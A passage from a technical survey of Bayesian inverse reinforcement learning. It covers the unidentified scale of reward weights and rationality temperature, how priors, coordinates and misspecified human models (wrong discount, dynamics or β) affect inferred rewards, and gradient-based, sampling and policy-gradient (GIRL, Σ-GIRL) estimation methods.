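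The analyst can't find the mistake by testing predictions, because all three priors lead to the same forecast of 88%. Comparing how probable each prior made the data, a standard way to choose between Bayesian models, doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it favors the strong prior. A product of 2 was 1.25 times as probable under the strong prior as with λ = 1, and 2.5 times as probable as with λ = 0.11, because the looser priors spread their probability over more extreme products.

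### How to read the interval

Gustafson asks whether the shape of a posterior is useful when the data identify only a range. In one test case, a medical trial, some patients never take the treatment and others always take it, regardless of their assigned group. Even unlimited data can't show how the patients who never take it would have responded, so the data only narrow the average effect to an interval. Gustafson drew 10,000 sets of true values and compared how much probability density different methods put on the true effect. Bayesian updating on the ends of the interval typically gave 15% more density than cutting off the prior at those ends. Using the remaining information in the data added another 2.4%.

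That gain is real, but Gustafson drew the true values from the same prior that the analyst used, and says the gain depends on this. The experiment shows that a correct prior helps, but not how an analyst would know that a prior on β is correct.

The interval can mislead about a particular expert even when the prior rules nothing out. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that in large samples the most probable region of a posterior leaves out some of the values that the data allow. Suppose the analyst knows that β is between 1 and 4, treats every value of log β in that range as equally probable, and has a flat prior on log w. If the product βw is 2, w can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and the central 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 1.93. An expert with β = 4 and w = 0.5 falls outside that interval however many choices the analyst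 records. The 95% is an average over experts drawn from the prior, and this expert is at the edge of the prior's range.

### The peak depends on the coordinates

The table gives medians, which are the same whether the analyst works with w or log w, while MAP estimates depend on that choice. A density measures probability per unit, and a unit of log w covers a wider range of w when w is large. Converting a density over log w into one over w therefore means dividing by w, which moves the peak down. With λ = 1, the same posterior peaks at w = 1.41 as a density over log w and at w = 0.86 as a density over w. With λ = 100, the estimate drops only from 1.99 to 1.97, but with λ = 0.11 it drops from 1.07 to 0.44.

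If the analyst maximises over w and β together, the outcome depends on how the program stores each of them. These are the results for λ = 1:

| Coordinates | MAP estimate of w |
|---|---|
| log w and log β | 1.41 |
| w and log β | 0.86 |
| log w and β | 2.33 |
| w and β | 1.41 |

The first and last rows agree because the conversion divides the density by wβ, which equals 2 everywhere on the line of possible answers. The middle two rows differ by a factor of 2.7, as much as a substantial change of prior would produce. Along identified directions, the choice of coordinates stops mattering as data accumulate, because the likelihood narrows until the conversion factor is nearly constant across it.

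A flat prior on the reward does not avoid the problem, because it need not be flat over behaviour, as in the example of the motorway and the coast road. The layout of the choices alone can make some policies more probable than others. Suppose a commuter can take the bus or go to the station, where there is a fast train and a slow one. The three journeys have independent rewards drawn from the same uniform distribution, with no discounting. Going to the station and taking the fast train is the best policy whenever the fast train has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/3. Taking the bus, but choosing the fast train if ever at the station, is best only when the rewards rank bus, fast train, slow train, which has a probability of 1/6. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that such imbalances arise for both perfectly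 optimal and Boltzmann experts, and concludes that a uniform distribution over rewards encodes prior knowledge that the analyst does not have.

### When an error of scale does harm

In the original task, the analyst with the strong prior still picks the right action, because the scale of w does not affect the best policy. But suppose the better action now carries a fee of 1, in the same units as w. An expert with w = 0.5 should stop taking it. The analyst with λ = 100 estimates the benefit at 1.99 and recommends paying, which leaves the expert 0.5 worse off every time. The other two medians, 1.41 and 1.07, are also above 1 and lead to the same bad advice. But under those two posteriors, the chance that the fee isn't worth paying is 31% and 47%, compared with practically zero under the strong prior, so an analyst with either one might decide to find out more about β first.

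The additional error that Villin and colleagues derive for a wrong β has the same source. They score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so a reward of the wrong size gives the bonus too much or too little weight.

An analyst who distrusts every prior could use a worst-case rule instead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the data, whereas a Bayesian would minimise the average loss. If β is between 1 and 4, w is between 0.5 and 2, so paying the fee could leave the expert 0.5 worse off, while refusing would leave the expert no worse off. The rule then favours refusing. If loss means regret, it favours paying, because refusing could forgo a net gain of 1 and paying could lose only 0.5. With no bounds on β, w could be any positive number, and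 the regret from refusing would have no limit. An analyst using this rule still has to assume a range for β, which is a weaker assumption about the expert than a distribution.

### Wrong temperature, discount or dynamics

An analyst can be wrong about more than β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical errors, where the chosen family of functions can't represent the expert's policy or values, from behavioural errors, where the expert doesn't follow the assumed decision rule. With a behavioural error, the method still recovers a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the expert's.

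*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the analyst's model of the expert's behaviour are harmless. The analyst assumes that the expert maps rewards to policies by a function f, but the expert actually uses another function g. With unlimited data, the analyst finds some reward R_h for which f(R_h) equals the observed policy g(R), where R is the true reward. The error is harmless if R_h must agree with R, which the paper defines in two ways. The weaker standard is that both have the same optimal policies. The stricter one is that both rank all policies in the same order, which in the notation used here means that they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor.

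| What the analyst gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| β, for a Boltzmann expert | Yes | Yes |
| The rule, if the expert tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Yes | Not in general |
| The discount factor γ | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The first two rows assume that the analyst uses a Boltzmann model. Under the stricter standard, this model is robust only to a wrong β. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error.

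The commuter's shaped rewards show why γ is so critical. They include a reward of 9 for travelling to the office and a penalty of 1 for each further step there, which cancel at γ = 0.9. An analyst who assumes that value could therefore add any multiple of them to the estimate without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the commuter's discount factor is really 0.89, the penalties for staying at the office add up to only 8.09, so going there for good yields a net reward of 0.91. If the added rewards are multiplied by 100, the net reward is 91, which could outweigh every real preference the commuter has. An error of only 0.01 in γ can have this effect because the demonstrations don't limit the multiplier.

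Errors about the environment have a similar effect if the reward can depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate allow. Suppose a walker gains 100 if the weather stays dry and loses 100 if it rains. When the chance of rain is 50%, the walker has no reason to prefer going out to staying in, but at 49%, going out is worth 2 on average.

Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in γ need not lead to a similar reward, a question the 2022 paper had left open. To compare two rewards, they take the smallest version of each that shaping can produce, rescale both to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The resulting distance is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for exact opposites. They prove that if γ is wrong by any amount, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5,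 which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards. The same is true of the transition probabilities, but a wrong β leaves the distance at 0.

They also show that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. At β = 1, an expert with w = 0.001 takes the first of two actions 50.025% of the time, and one with w = −0.001 takes it 49.975% of the time. The policies are almost identical, but the rescaled rewards are exact opposites. The reversal does little harm here, since an analyst who confuses these two experts would lose them at most 0.001 in reward per choice. But the same reversal can happen with a reward of ordinary size if it consists almost entirely of shaping.

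These worst-case theorems prove that some reward exists for which the analyst goes badly wrong, and the multiplier of 100 in the commuter's case shows what such a reward may look like. A prior on w makes large multiples of a shaping term improbable, so here a prior on the reward protects against a mistake about the expert. Skalse and Abate's first paper contains a simple version of this idea. If the true reward belongs to some set with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm returns a reward from that set whenever one fits, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Restricting the set can remove the bad cases. For instance, if only a single transition carries any reward, an error in γ does not change which policies are optimal. However, it is difficult to find a restriction that the true reward satisfies.

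The purpose of the inference also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate the expert doesn't need the expert's real preferences, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation. Their warnings are for people who want to know what the expert wants.

### How far a small error in the human model can move the reward

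In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the same question but measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the expert's action probabilities to the model's.

Hong and colleagues first show that, for any model with continuous actions and any data set, an expert can differ from the model by as little as you like in every state and still lead the analyst to more than half the largest possible squared error. In their example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a w near 1 favours actions near 1. The analyst sees a single action, at 1, and infers that w is near 1. In fact w is near 0, but the expert has a quirk that makes a narrow range of actions near 1 a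 billion times more probable. If the range is narrow enough, the quirk barely affects the expert's overall behaviour, even though it produced the one action the analyst saw. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions.

Their second result gives a condition under which small errors stay small. Suppose that the log probability of every action, as a function of w, curves downwards by at least c everywhere, a property called strong log-concavity. Then

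E‖w̃ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) D

where w̃ is the inferred weight vector and D is the divergence at the true w, averaged over the states that the expert visits. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. Maximum likelihood picks the w̃ at which the model's predictions come closest to the expert's behaviour. Moving from there to the true w raises the divergence by at most D, since it ends at D and can't have started below zero. The curvature means that it rises by at least (c/2)‖w̃ − w‖².

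We can test the bound on the two-action expert with β = 4 and w = 0.5, who chooses the better action 88% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 would predict 62% at the true w, so D is 0.168. For w between 0 and 2, the curvature of the analyst's model is at least 0.105, so the squared error is at most 3.2. The analyst infers w = 2, so the actual squared error is 2.25.

If β is unknown and the analyst estimates it along with w, the curvature along the direction of scale is zero and the bound becomes infinite. The same happens along any shaping direction. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a single reward fits best, so their reassuring result applies only to identified directions. The condition can fail even in those directions. In a small grid they describe, moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of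 moving up falls and then rises as the parameter increases.

They also bound D for two common biases. If the expert's discount factor is γ′ and the analyst assumes γ, then with |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max,

D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

The bound for mistaken transition probabilities has a similar form. Both bounds shrink to zero as the analyst's model improves, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound for a mistaken discount factor allows a divergence of 9.1. Assigning all five actions equal probability, regardless of the reward, would give a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6.

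The 2022 experiments were more encouraging than the formulas. Hong and colleagues simulated experts in three grid worlds, where an expert could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some experts underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. For both kinds, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this human policy.

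Two features of these tests made success easier. Each reward had only one unknown number, so there was little about it that the data could fail to identify. The improved models of the human players were also mixtures that included the human policy itself, which guaranteed that they moved towards the truth. A psychologist refining a theory of human error has no such guarantee.

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. Doubling a reward can produce a large squared distance without changing how it ranks policies, while reversing a very small reward produces a small distance but reverses every ranking. Skalse and Abate's own measure has the opposite weakness. If an analyst infers w = 1.99 for an expert with w = 0.5, it gives a distance of exactly zero, even though the analyst would still tell the expert to pay the fee.

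## Computing the estimate by following the gradient of the posterior

The MAP estimate seldom has a closed formula, so analysts search for it by gradient ascent. They start from a guess, work out which small change in w and β would raise the log posterior fastest, take a step that way and repeat. The search depends on how the value of an action responds to the reward weights. Write ψ(s,a) for the gradient of Q(s,a; w) with respect to w, a vector with one entry per feature. Differentiating the logarithm of the Boltzmann policy gives, for a single choice,

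∇_w log π(a|s) = β [ ψ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ψ(s,b) ]

The bracket compares the chosen action with the average action under the model's current policy. Let g be the sum of these brackets over all demonstrated choices. The gradient of the log posterior then has two parts:

with respect to w: β g + ∇ log p(w)

with respect to β: w·g + d log p(β)/dβ

For an expert who follows Q∗, w·ψ(s,a) equals Q∗(s,a), so w·g is the total by which the chosen actions' values exceed the average value under the model. If this total is positive, raising β makes the chosen actions more probable. A Gaussian prior on β with mean β₀ adds −λ(β − β₀) to the gradient, which pulls β back towards β₀ more strongly the further away it is.

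Soft action values also depend on β directly, because they include a bonus for future randomness that shrinks as β grows. Rawat and Rust split the soft value into a reward part and a bonus part. When we differentiate βQ with respect to β, the bonus part cancels and the reward part, w·ψ, remains. The formula with w·g therefore holds for both kinds of expert.

An expert chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by w, and picks the better one 88 times in 100. At w = β = 1, the model predicts 73.1 such choices. Here ψ is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other, so g = 88 − 73.1 = 14.9. Both components of the likelihood gradient are 14.9, and the first step raises w and β by the same amount.

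### How an action's value responds to the weights

For a fixed policy, ψ(s,a) is just the feature expectations of taking action a and then following the policy, since value is linear in w. An optimal policy changes with w, which seems to complicate matters, but a small change in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value. We can therefore differentiate as if the policy stayed put:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Σ_b π(b|s′) ψ(s′,b)

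This is a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, and a program can solve it one feature at a time. The policy π is the Boltzmann policy for soft action values and the greedy policy, which always takes the best action, for Q∗. The averages in g use the Boltzmann policy in both cases. Differentiating through T gives the same kind of equation for gradients with respect to an internal model.

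Suppose a commuter at the station can take a fast train with reward weight 3 or a slow one with weight 2. Under Q∗, the station's value is 3, and its gradient is 1 for the fast train's weight and 0 for the slow one's. Raising the slow train's weight doesn't change the value until the weight passes 3, when the gradient switches to 0 and 1. The value has a kink at the tie, where any weighted average of the two gradients is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the function from below. With soft values and β = 1, the gradient at the original weights is 0.73 and 0.27, and it changes smoothly as the weights change. Choi and Kim proved that Q∗ is convex in the reward and has a gradient almost everywhere, so an ascent will rarely land on a kink.

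With soft action values and complete trajectories, weighting the choice at step t by γ^t simplifies g further. The average value gradient at each state cancels the future-value term in the previous step's gradient, apart from noise in the transitions. This leaves the expert's discounted feature totals minus the model's. The ascent stops when these totals match if the prior is flat, but a Gaussian prior on w stops it earlier, when the remaining gap balances the gradient of the log prior.

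This version of the problem is concave in w at a fixed β, so any local maximum is also a global one. The likelihood built on Q∗ is not guaranteed to be concave, and Choi and Kim accept that their search may end at a local maximum.

### Along the ridge

Move a little in the direction (w, −β), which enlarges the weights and lowers β in proportion. The log likelihood changes at the rate

w·(βg) − β(w·g) = 0

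In the example, both terms are 14.9, so their difference is zero. The difference is zero at every w and β, for any demonstrations, so the likelihood is constant along this direction and only the gradient of the log prior can move the estimate along it.

Without a prior, the ascent still gives an answer, but that answer depends on the starting guess. The initial β then acts, in effect, as an unstated prior. With very small steps, ‖w‖² and β² grow at the same rate, 2β(w·g), so the difference ‖w‖² − β² stays constant. Starting from w = β = 1, the search stops at w = β = 1.41. Starting from w = 1 and β = 4, it stops at w = 0.51 and β = 3.91, and swapping the starting values swaps the results. All three results fit the 88 choices perfectly.

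Adding a prior gives the ridge a slope, but the search may take a long time to follow it. Suppose the analyst works with log w and log β and gives each a standard Gaussian prior. With 100 choices, the posterior curves about 85 times more sharply across the ridge than along it. The step size must be small enough for the sharper curvature, or the search will overshoot. If the step size is the reciprocal of that curvature, the remaining distance along the ridge halves about every 59 steps. With 10,000 choices, halving it takes about 5,800 steps. More data therefore slow the search along the ridge, and an analyst who stops as soon as the fit to the data stops improving will report a point that still depends on the starting guess.

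### From matching policies to maximum likelihood

Economists were already computing such estimates in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust describe the nested fixed-point algorithm of 1988, in which an outer loop adjusts the parameters to increase the likelihood and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation again for each trial value of the parameters.

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) derived the equation for ψ under Q∗ and proved that it gives the gradient except on a set of measure zero. Its method, policy matching, fixes β, uses no prior, and minimises the squared difference between the model's action probabilities and the expert's observed frequencies instead of maximising a likelihood.

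They also worried about redundant parameters. An ordinary gradient depends on the units of the features, so they used natural gradients, which measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. In a 10 × 10 grid with five features, they compared both versions with a method from Abbeel and Ng that matches feature expectations. These are the average errors in the resulting policies:

| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Abbeel and Ng's method |
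|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linear mixtures of the true ones | 0.0000 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| The true ones plus random noise | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Natural gradients clearly helped when the features were mixed or noisy. They did badly in Choi and Kim's larger grids, where policy matching lost between 1.08 and 12.84 in value with natural gradients and between 0.15 and 1.91 with plain ones. Choi and Kim suspect that the measure of step length works poorly with many weights.

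Natural gradients would also interfere with a prior on β. They measure a step by how much it changes the policy, so a step along the ridge, which leaves the policy unchanged, has length zero. Neu and Szepesvári's formula removes movement in such directions, so applying it to a posterior over w and β would discard the part of the gradient that comes from the prior alone. Adding the prior's curvature to this measure of length would fix the problem.

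Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, maximized likelihood instead of minimizing squared error. To make the likelihood differentiable, they replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the action values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities. They set β to 0.5, used no priors and ran 100 rounds of value iteration. They left open whether the iteration converges over an infinite horizon.

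In one of their examples, the likelihood leads the algorithm to infer a preference from very little evidence. An expert crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a goal by a shortest path that happens to miss some puddles. The expert may have chosen this path arbitrarily from many equally short ones, but the algorithm gave puddles a lower weight than dry ground, because a dislike of puddles makes that path more probable. With a prior that held the two weights close together, the algorithm would have needed more than one path to infer that dislike.

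In a 16 × 16 grid with 16 weights, their method earned more reward than six alternatives once it had 30 or more trajectories. They then used it to sort unlabelled trajectories by intention, such as separating drivers who avoid collisions from drivers who seek them out. They gave each group its own w but kept β at 0.5 for everyone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline that makes the opposite assumption, that all demonstrators share one reward and each has its own β, fixed before fitting starts. Because of the scale ambiguity, we cannot tell from choices alone which assumption is right when demonstrators differ only in how consistent they are.

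### Old algorithms as choices of prior and likelihood

Choi and Kim put a prior back into the objective in the same year. They wrote the posterior as proportional to exp(β f(D; w)) p(w), where f measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations. They showed that several existing algorithms return the MAP estimate for some choice of f and p(w).

| Algorithm | What f rewards | Prior on w |
|---|---|---|
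| Ng and Russell's, from sampled trajectories | The expert's value coming close to the optimal value | Flat |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same, or the same gap squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The optimal policy doing well on its worst feature, compared with the expert | Flat |
| Policy matching | Small squared differences in action probabilities | Flat |
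| Maximum entropy IRL | High probability of the observed trajectories | Flat |

The last column lists priors on the reward only. Assumptions about the expert are in f and in β, which Choi and Kim treat as a fixed scaling factor. Two people using policy matching with different values of β would therefore have the same prior in this table but get different estimates. The framework could accommodate a prior on β, but this would require the normalised Boltzmann likelihood given earlier. Without a normalising sum that depends on β, β would only multiply f, and the best β would be zero or infinite depending on the sign of f.

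Their gradient method saves time by reusing earlier results, since an optimal policy stays optimal over a whole region of rewards. Linear inequalities describe each region, so the program can check whether a new w falls inside a region it has already visited and, if so, reuse the stored policy and value gradient. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

They compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir's sampler computes, using the same likelihood and priors for both. In each grid the learner had ten trajectories of 50 steps. The results for the 32 × 32 grids were as follows:

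| Prior on w | Number of weights | Error in w, mean | Error in w, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Flat | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

MAP was better on both measures under the Gaussian prior from which Choi and Kim drew the weights, but their conclusion that it was consistently better does not hold under the flat prior. There, the MAP weights were further from the true weights than the posterior mean was in all four comparable tests, including two in smaller grids, though MAP gave the better policy in three of the four. The scale of w probably explains the larger errors. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so at a fixed β the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, and under a flat prior the posterior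 can peak at the edge of the permitted range. The posterior mean averages over that range, so it lies closer to the middle.

Their other test was a car race with 3,150 states and five features. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and driving fast at 0.1. Under a prior centred on 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else, the MAP estimate for speed was 0.29 and the posterior mean 0.32, both about three times the expert's value. The small difference between these estimates raised the number of steps needed to reach the goal from 24.8 under the MAP policy to 33.0 under the posterior-mean policy, which spent longer driving fast around the track. The expert needed 20.4 steps. The MAP weight for the goal was 1.00, which was both the true value and the centre of its prior, so the test could not show the effect of a badly centred prior.

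### Does the exact gradient matter?

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compares maximum likelihood with policy matching and MWAL, and tries three ways of computing ψ. The first iterates the fixed-point equation to convergence. The second treats the optimal policy as unchanged and solves a linear system. The third stops after one iteration of the fixed-point equation.

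The hardest problem was steering a sailing boat to a goal in changing winds, with a penalty of 100,000 for trying to sail straight into the wind. The expert's average return was −11.76, and each learner received 5,120 of its trajectories.

| Method | Iterated ψ | Linear system | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 |
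| MWAL | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 |
| Seconds taken by maximum likelihood | 332 | 53 | 35 |

The linear system has the same solution as the fixed-point equation, by Neu and Szepesvári's theorem, so the first two columns differ only in how that solution is computed. This is why Ratia and colleagues, who call the linear system an approximation, found that it lost no accuracy. The one-step version really is an approximation, and it's striking that maximum likelihood still worked with it. MWAL failed with it in the grid worlds too, as one might expect of a method that depends on accurate feature expectations.

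Policy matching agreed with the expert in about 91% of states and maximum likelihood in about 94%, but a few wrong turns into the wind account for most of the difference in return. Policy matching's squared error may be part of the cause. Its gradient contains the model's probability for each action as an extra factor, so it becomes small when the model gives almost no probability to an action the expert took, while the likelihood gradient stays large.

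None of this tests a prior on the expert, because Ratia and colleagues fixed the temperature. They also required the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Together these assumptions fix the size of βw, which the data could have determined. Their scores depend only on the best policy for the learned reward, so an error in scale alone would not have affected them.

### Sampling the posterior instead of climbing it

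The gradient can also guide a sampler that explores the whole posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current estimate as a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest. It gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to trace its path, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. Over many pushes, the accepted points form a sample from the posterior.

The obstacle is cost, because each new reward requires solving a planning problem to find Q∗. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called ValueWalk, which proposes action values and works backwards to the reward:

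R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The sampler moves through action values Q, and computing the reward R from Q takes one pass through the Bellman equation instead of a full solution. The likelihood comes directly from Q and the prior from R. Because the prior is a density over rewards, the method multiplies it by a determinant to convert it to a density over action values. The same correction shifts a MAP estimate when the parameter changes from w to log w. Omitting the determinant made little difference to the samples.

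They compared their method's time per effective sample with that of Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk sampler and that of a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian steps. An effective sample is as much information as one independent sample would provide.

| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
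| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, using the gradient made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and avoiding the planning problem made it another 24 times faster. Sampling is still slow. On three standard control tasks, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, took 1 to 5 minutes. This method tracks only one set of action values, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing what to ask an expert next. QVIRL, a variational method from Bajgar and colleagues (2026), models uncertainty in the action values as well.

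ValueWalk takes β as given, like its predecessors. A sampler could treat log β as one more coordinate, but the ridge would slow it down too. With standard Gaussian priors on log w and log β and 10,000 choices, the ridge is about 90 times longer than it is wide, and its width limits how long the sampler's steps can be.

### What a single point hides

In ValueWalk's smallest test, an expert walks around a 3 × 3 grid to a final square worth 10, avoiding a square worth −30. Some samples gave the final square a positive reward, and others a mildly negative one. The final reward was negative only in samples where other squares were negative too, because an expert might head for a slightly unpleasant exit if staying in the grid were worse. This is potential shaping again, since at γ = 0.9, lowering the final reward by 15 and every other reward by 1.5 leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. A MAP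 estimate would give one value for the final square, with no sign that the expert might dislike it.

Another remedy, which takes less computation than sampling, is to measure the curvature at the peak and compute an interval as if the posterior were Gaussian. How well this works on a ridge depends on the coordinates. In the earlier example, βw is known to be exactly 2, and log w and log β have standard Gaussian priors. In logarithms the ridge is straight, and the method gives the correct 95% interval for w, 0.35 to 5.65. In w and β the ridge is a curve. The peak is still at w = 1.41, but the method follows the tangent there and gives −0.55 to 3.37. That interval excludes large weights and includes negative ones, which would mean that the expert prefers the action it avoids 88% of the time.

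## Estimating the policy first and the reward weights from its gradient

A two-stage method estimates the reward weights w without solving a planning problem for each trial w. The analyst first estimates the expert's policy parameters θ by behavioural cloning, then looks for reward weights under which no small change in θ would increase the expert's expected return.

If the expert's θ maximises the policy's value, w·μ(θ), the gradient with respect to θ is zero:

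J(θ) w = 0

J(θ) is the Jacobian of the feature expectations μ(θ). It has a row for each of the d policy parameters and a column for each of the m reward features. Each entry is the rate at which the expected total of one feature changes with one parameter.

Take a trolley that stands s metres from its target. A push a moves it to s′ = s + a, and each step costs q·s² + r·a². The expert always pushes a = −ks, closing a fraction k of the gap, so θ is the single number k. The features are −s² and −a², with weights w = (q, r), and there is no discounting. From a start 1 metre away, the feature totals and their Jacobian are

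μ(k) = ( −1/(k(2−k)), −k/(2−k) )

J(k) = 2/(2−k)² × ( (1−k)/k², −1 )

For gains below 1, pushing harder reduces the total squared distance and increases the total effort. Setting J(k)w to zero gives q/r = k²/(1−k), so an expert with k = 0.8 weights squared distance 3.2 times as heavily as effort. As before, this does not determine the scale of w.

### GIRL

Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, turned this condition into an algorithm called gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL). With an estimated Jacobian Ĵ, there may be no w for which the gradient is exactly zero, so GIRL makes it as short as possible:

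minimise ‖Ĵw‖² subject to w ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_m = 1

The constraints exclude w = 0 and fix the scale. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum. If the expert is not optimal for any reward in the class, the method returns the reward that would change the expert's parameters least. Pirotta and Restelli warn that this reward's optimal policy can be arbitrarily different from the expert's unless the remaining gradient is small.

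GIRL can estimate J from the demonstrations alone. The score, ∇_θ log π(a|s), is the direction to move θ to make an action more probable. GIRL multiplies each action's score by the feature totals that followed it, and averages over trajectories. Subtracting a typical total, called a baseline, reduces the noise. In a two-dimensional control problem like the trolley's, the error was larger with 1,000 trajectories and no baseline than with 10 trajectories and a baseline.

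For linear rewards, a faster version called PGIRL computes w directly as a null vector of ĴᵀĴ. On a five-dimensional problem with 1,000 trajectories it took under 2 seconds, while GIRL took between 4 minutes and an hour. Pirotta and Restelli bound its error by

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ √( 2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²)) )

Here ε is the largest error in any column of Ĵ, and ρ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape spanned by the columns. For small errors the bound is about ε/ρ. If the columns nearly line up, ρ is tiny, and even an accurate Jacobian can give poor weights.

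In these tests, the algorithm had the expert's true policy. Pirotta and Restelli also tried a one-dimensional problem in which they had to clone the policy, using three families: linear in the state, cubic, and a sum of five bell-shaped bumps. The error fell steadily for the linear and cubic families. For the bumps, one of the three gradient estimators had not improved after 1,000 trajectories. Choosing a family is an infinitely strong prior on θ, since it sets every omitted term to zero.

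### Σ-GIRL and noise in the Jacobian

GIRL treats every entry of the Jacobian as equally reliable. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, let the entries differ. Their method, Σ-GIRL, models Ĵ as a Gaussian draw around an unknown true Jacobian M, with covariance Σ/n after n trajectories. It looks for the M closest to Ĵ that some admissible w makes zero:

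minimise ‖vec(Ĵ − M)‖² weighted by Σ⁻¹, over w and M, subject to Mw = 0

The operator vec stacks the columns into one long vector. Uncertain entries can move a long way at little cost. For a given w, the best M has a closed form, which leaves a problem in w alone:

minimise (Ĵw)ᵀ C(w)⁻¹ (Ĵw), with C(w) = (w⊗I)ᵀ Σ (w⊗I)

C(w)/n is the covariance of the estimated gradient Ĵw, so the method measures how many standard errors the gradient is from zero. This objective is not convex in general. It reduces to GIRL's objective if every column of Ĵ has exactly the same error and the errors for different policy parameters are independent and equally large.

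If the true Jacobian has rank m − 1 and its (m − 1)th singular value is s, then

E‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ √( 16 d m ‖Σ‖ / (s² n) )

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest singular value of J is zero because J maps the true w to zero, and s is the smallest of the others. Halving s has the same effect on the bound as discarding three quarters of the trajectories.

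Ramponi and colleagues tested Σ-GIRL on a two-dimensional control problem with four equal weights, in which the expert's actions had a noise variance of 0.1 in one dimension and 2 in the other. Σ-GIRL came closer to the true weights than GIRL did, and policies trained on its rewards performed better. In a continuous grid world where the expert cared 100 times as much about one region as about another, Σ-GIRL recovered the true weights almost exactly from 30 trajectories. GIRL's weights were still good, while two other methods did much worse.

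Σ describes the sampling noise in Ĵ, and the method treats the cloned θ̂ as exact. An analyst with a posterior over θ could add a second covariance to Σ to account for how much Ĵ would change as θ̂ varied over that posterior. A prior on θ would then affect the stated uncertainty as well as the estimate.

### LOGEL and an expert who is still learning

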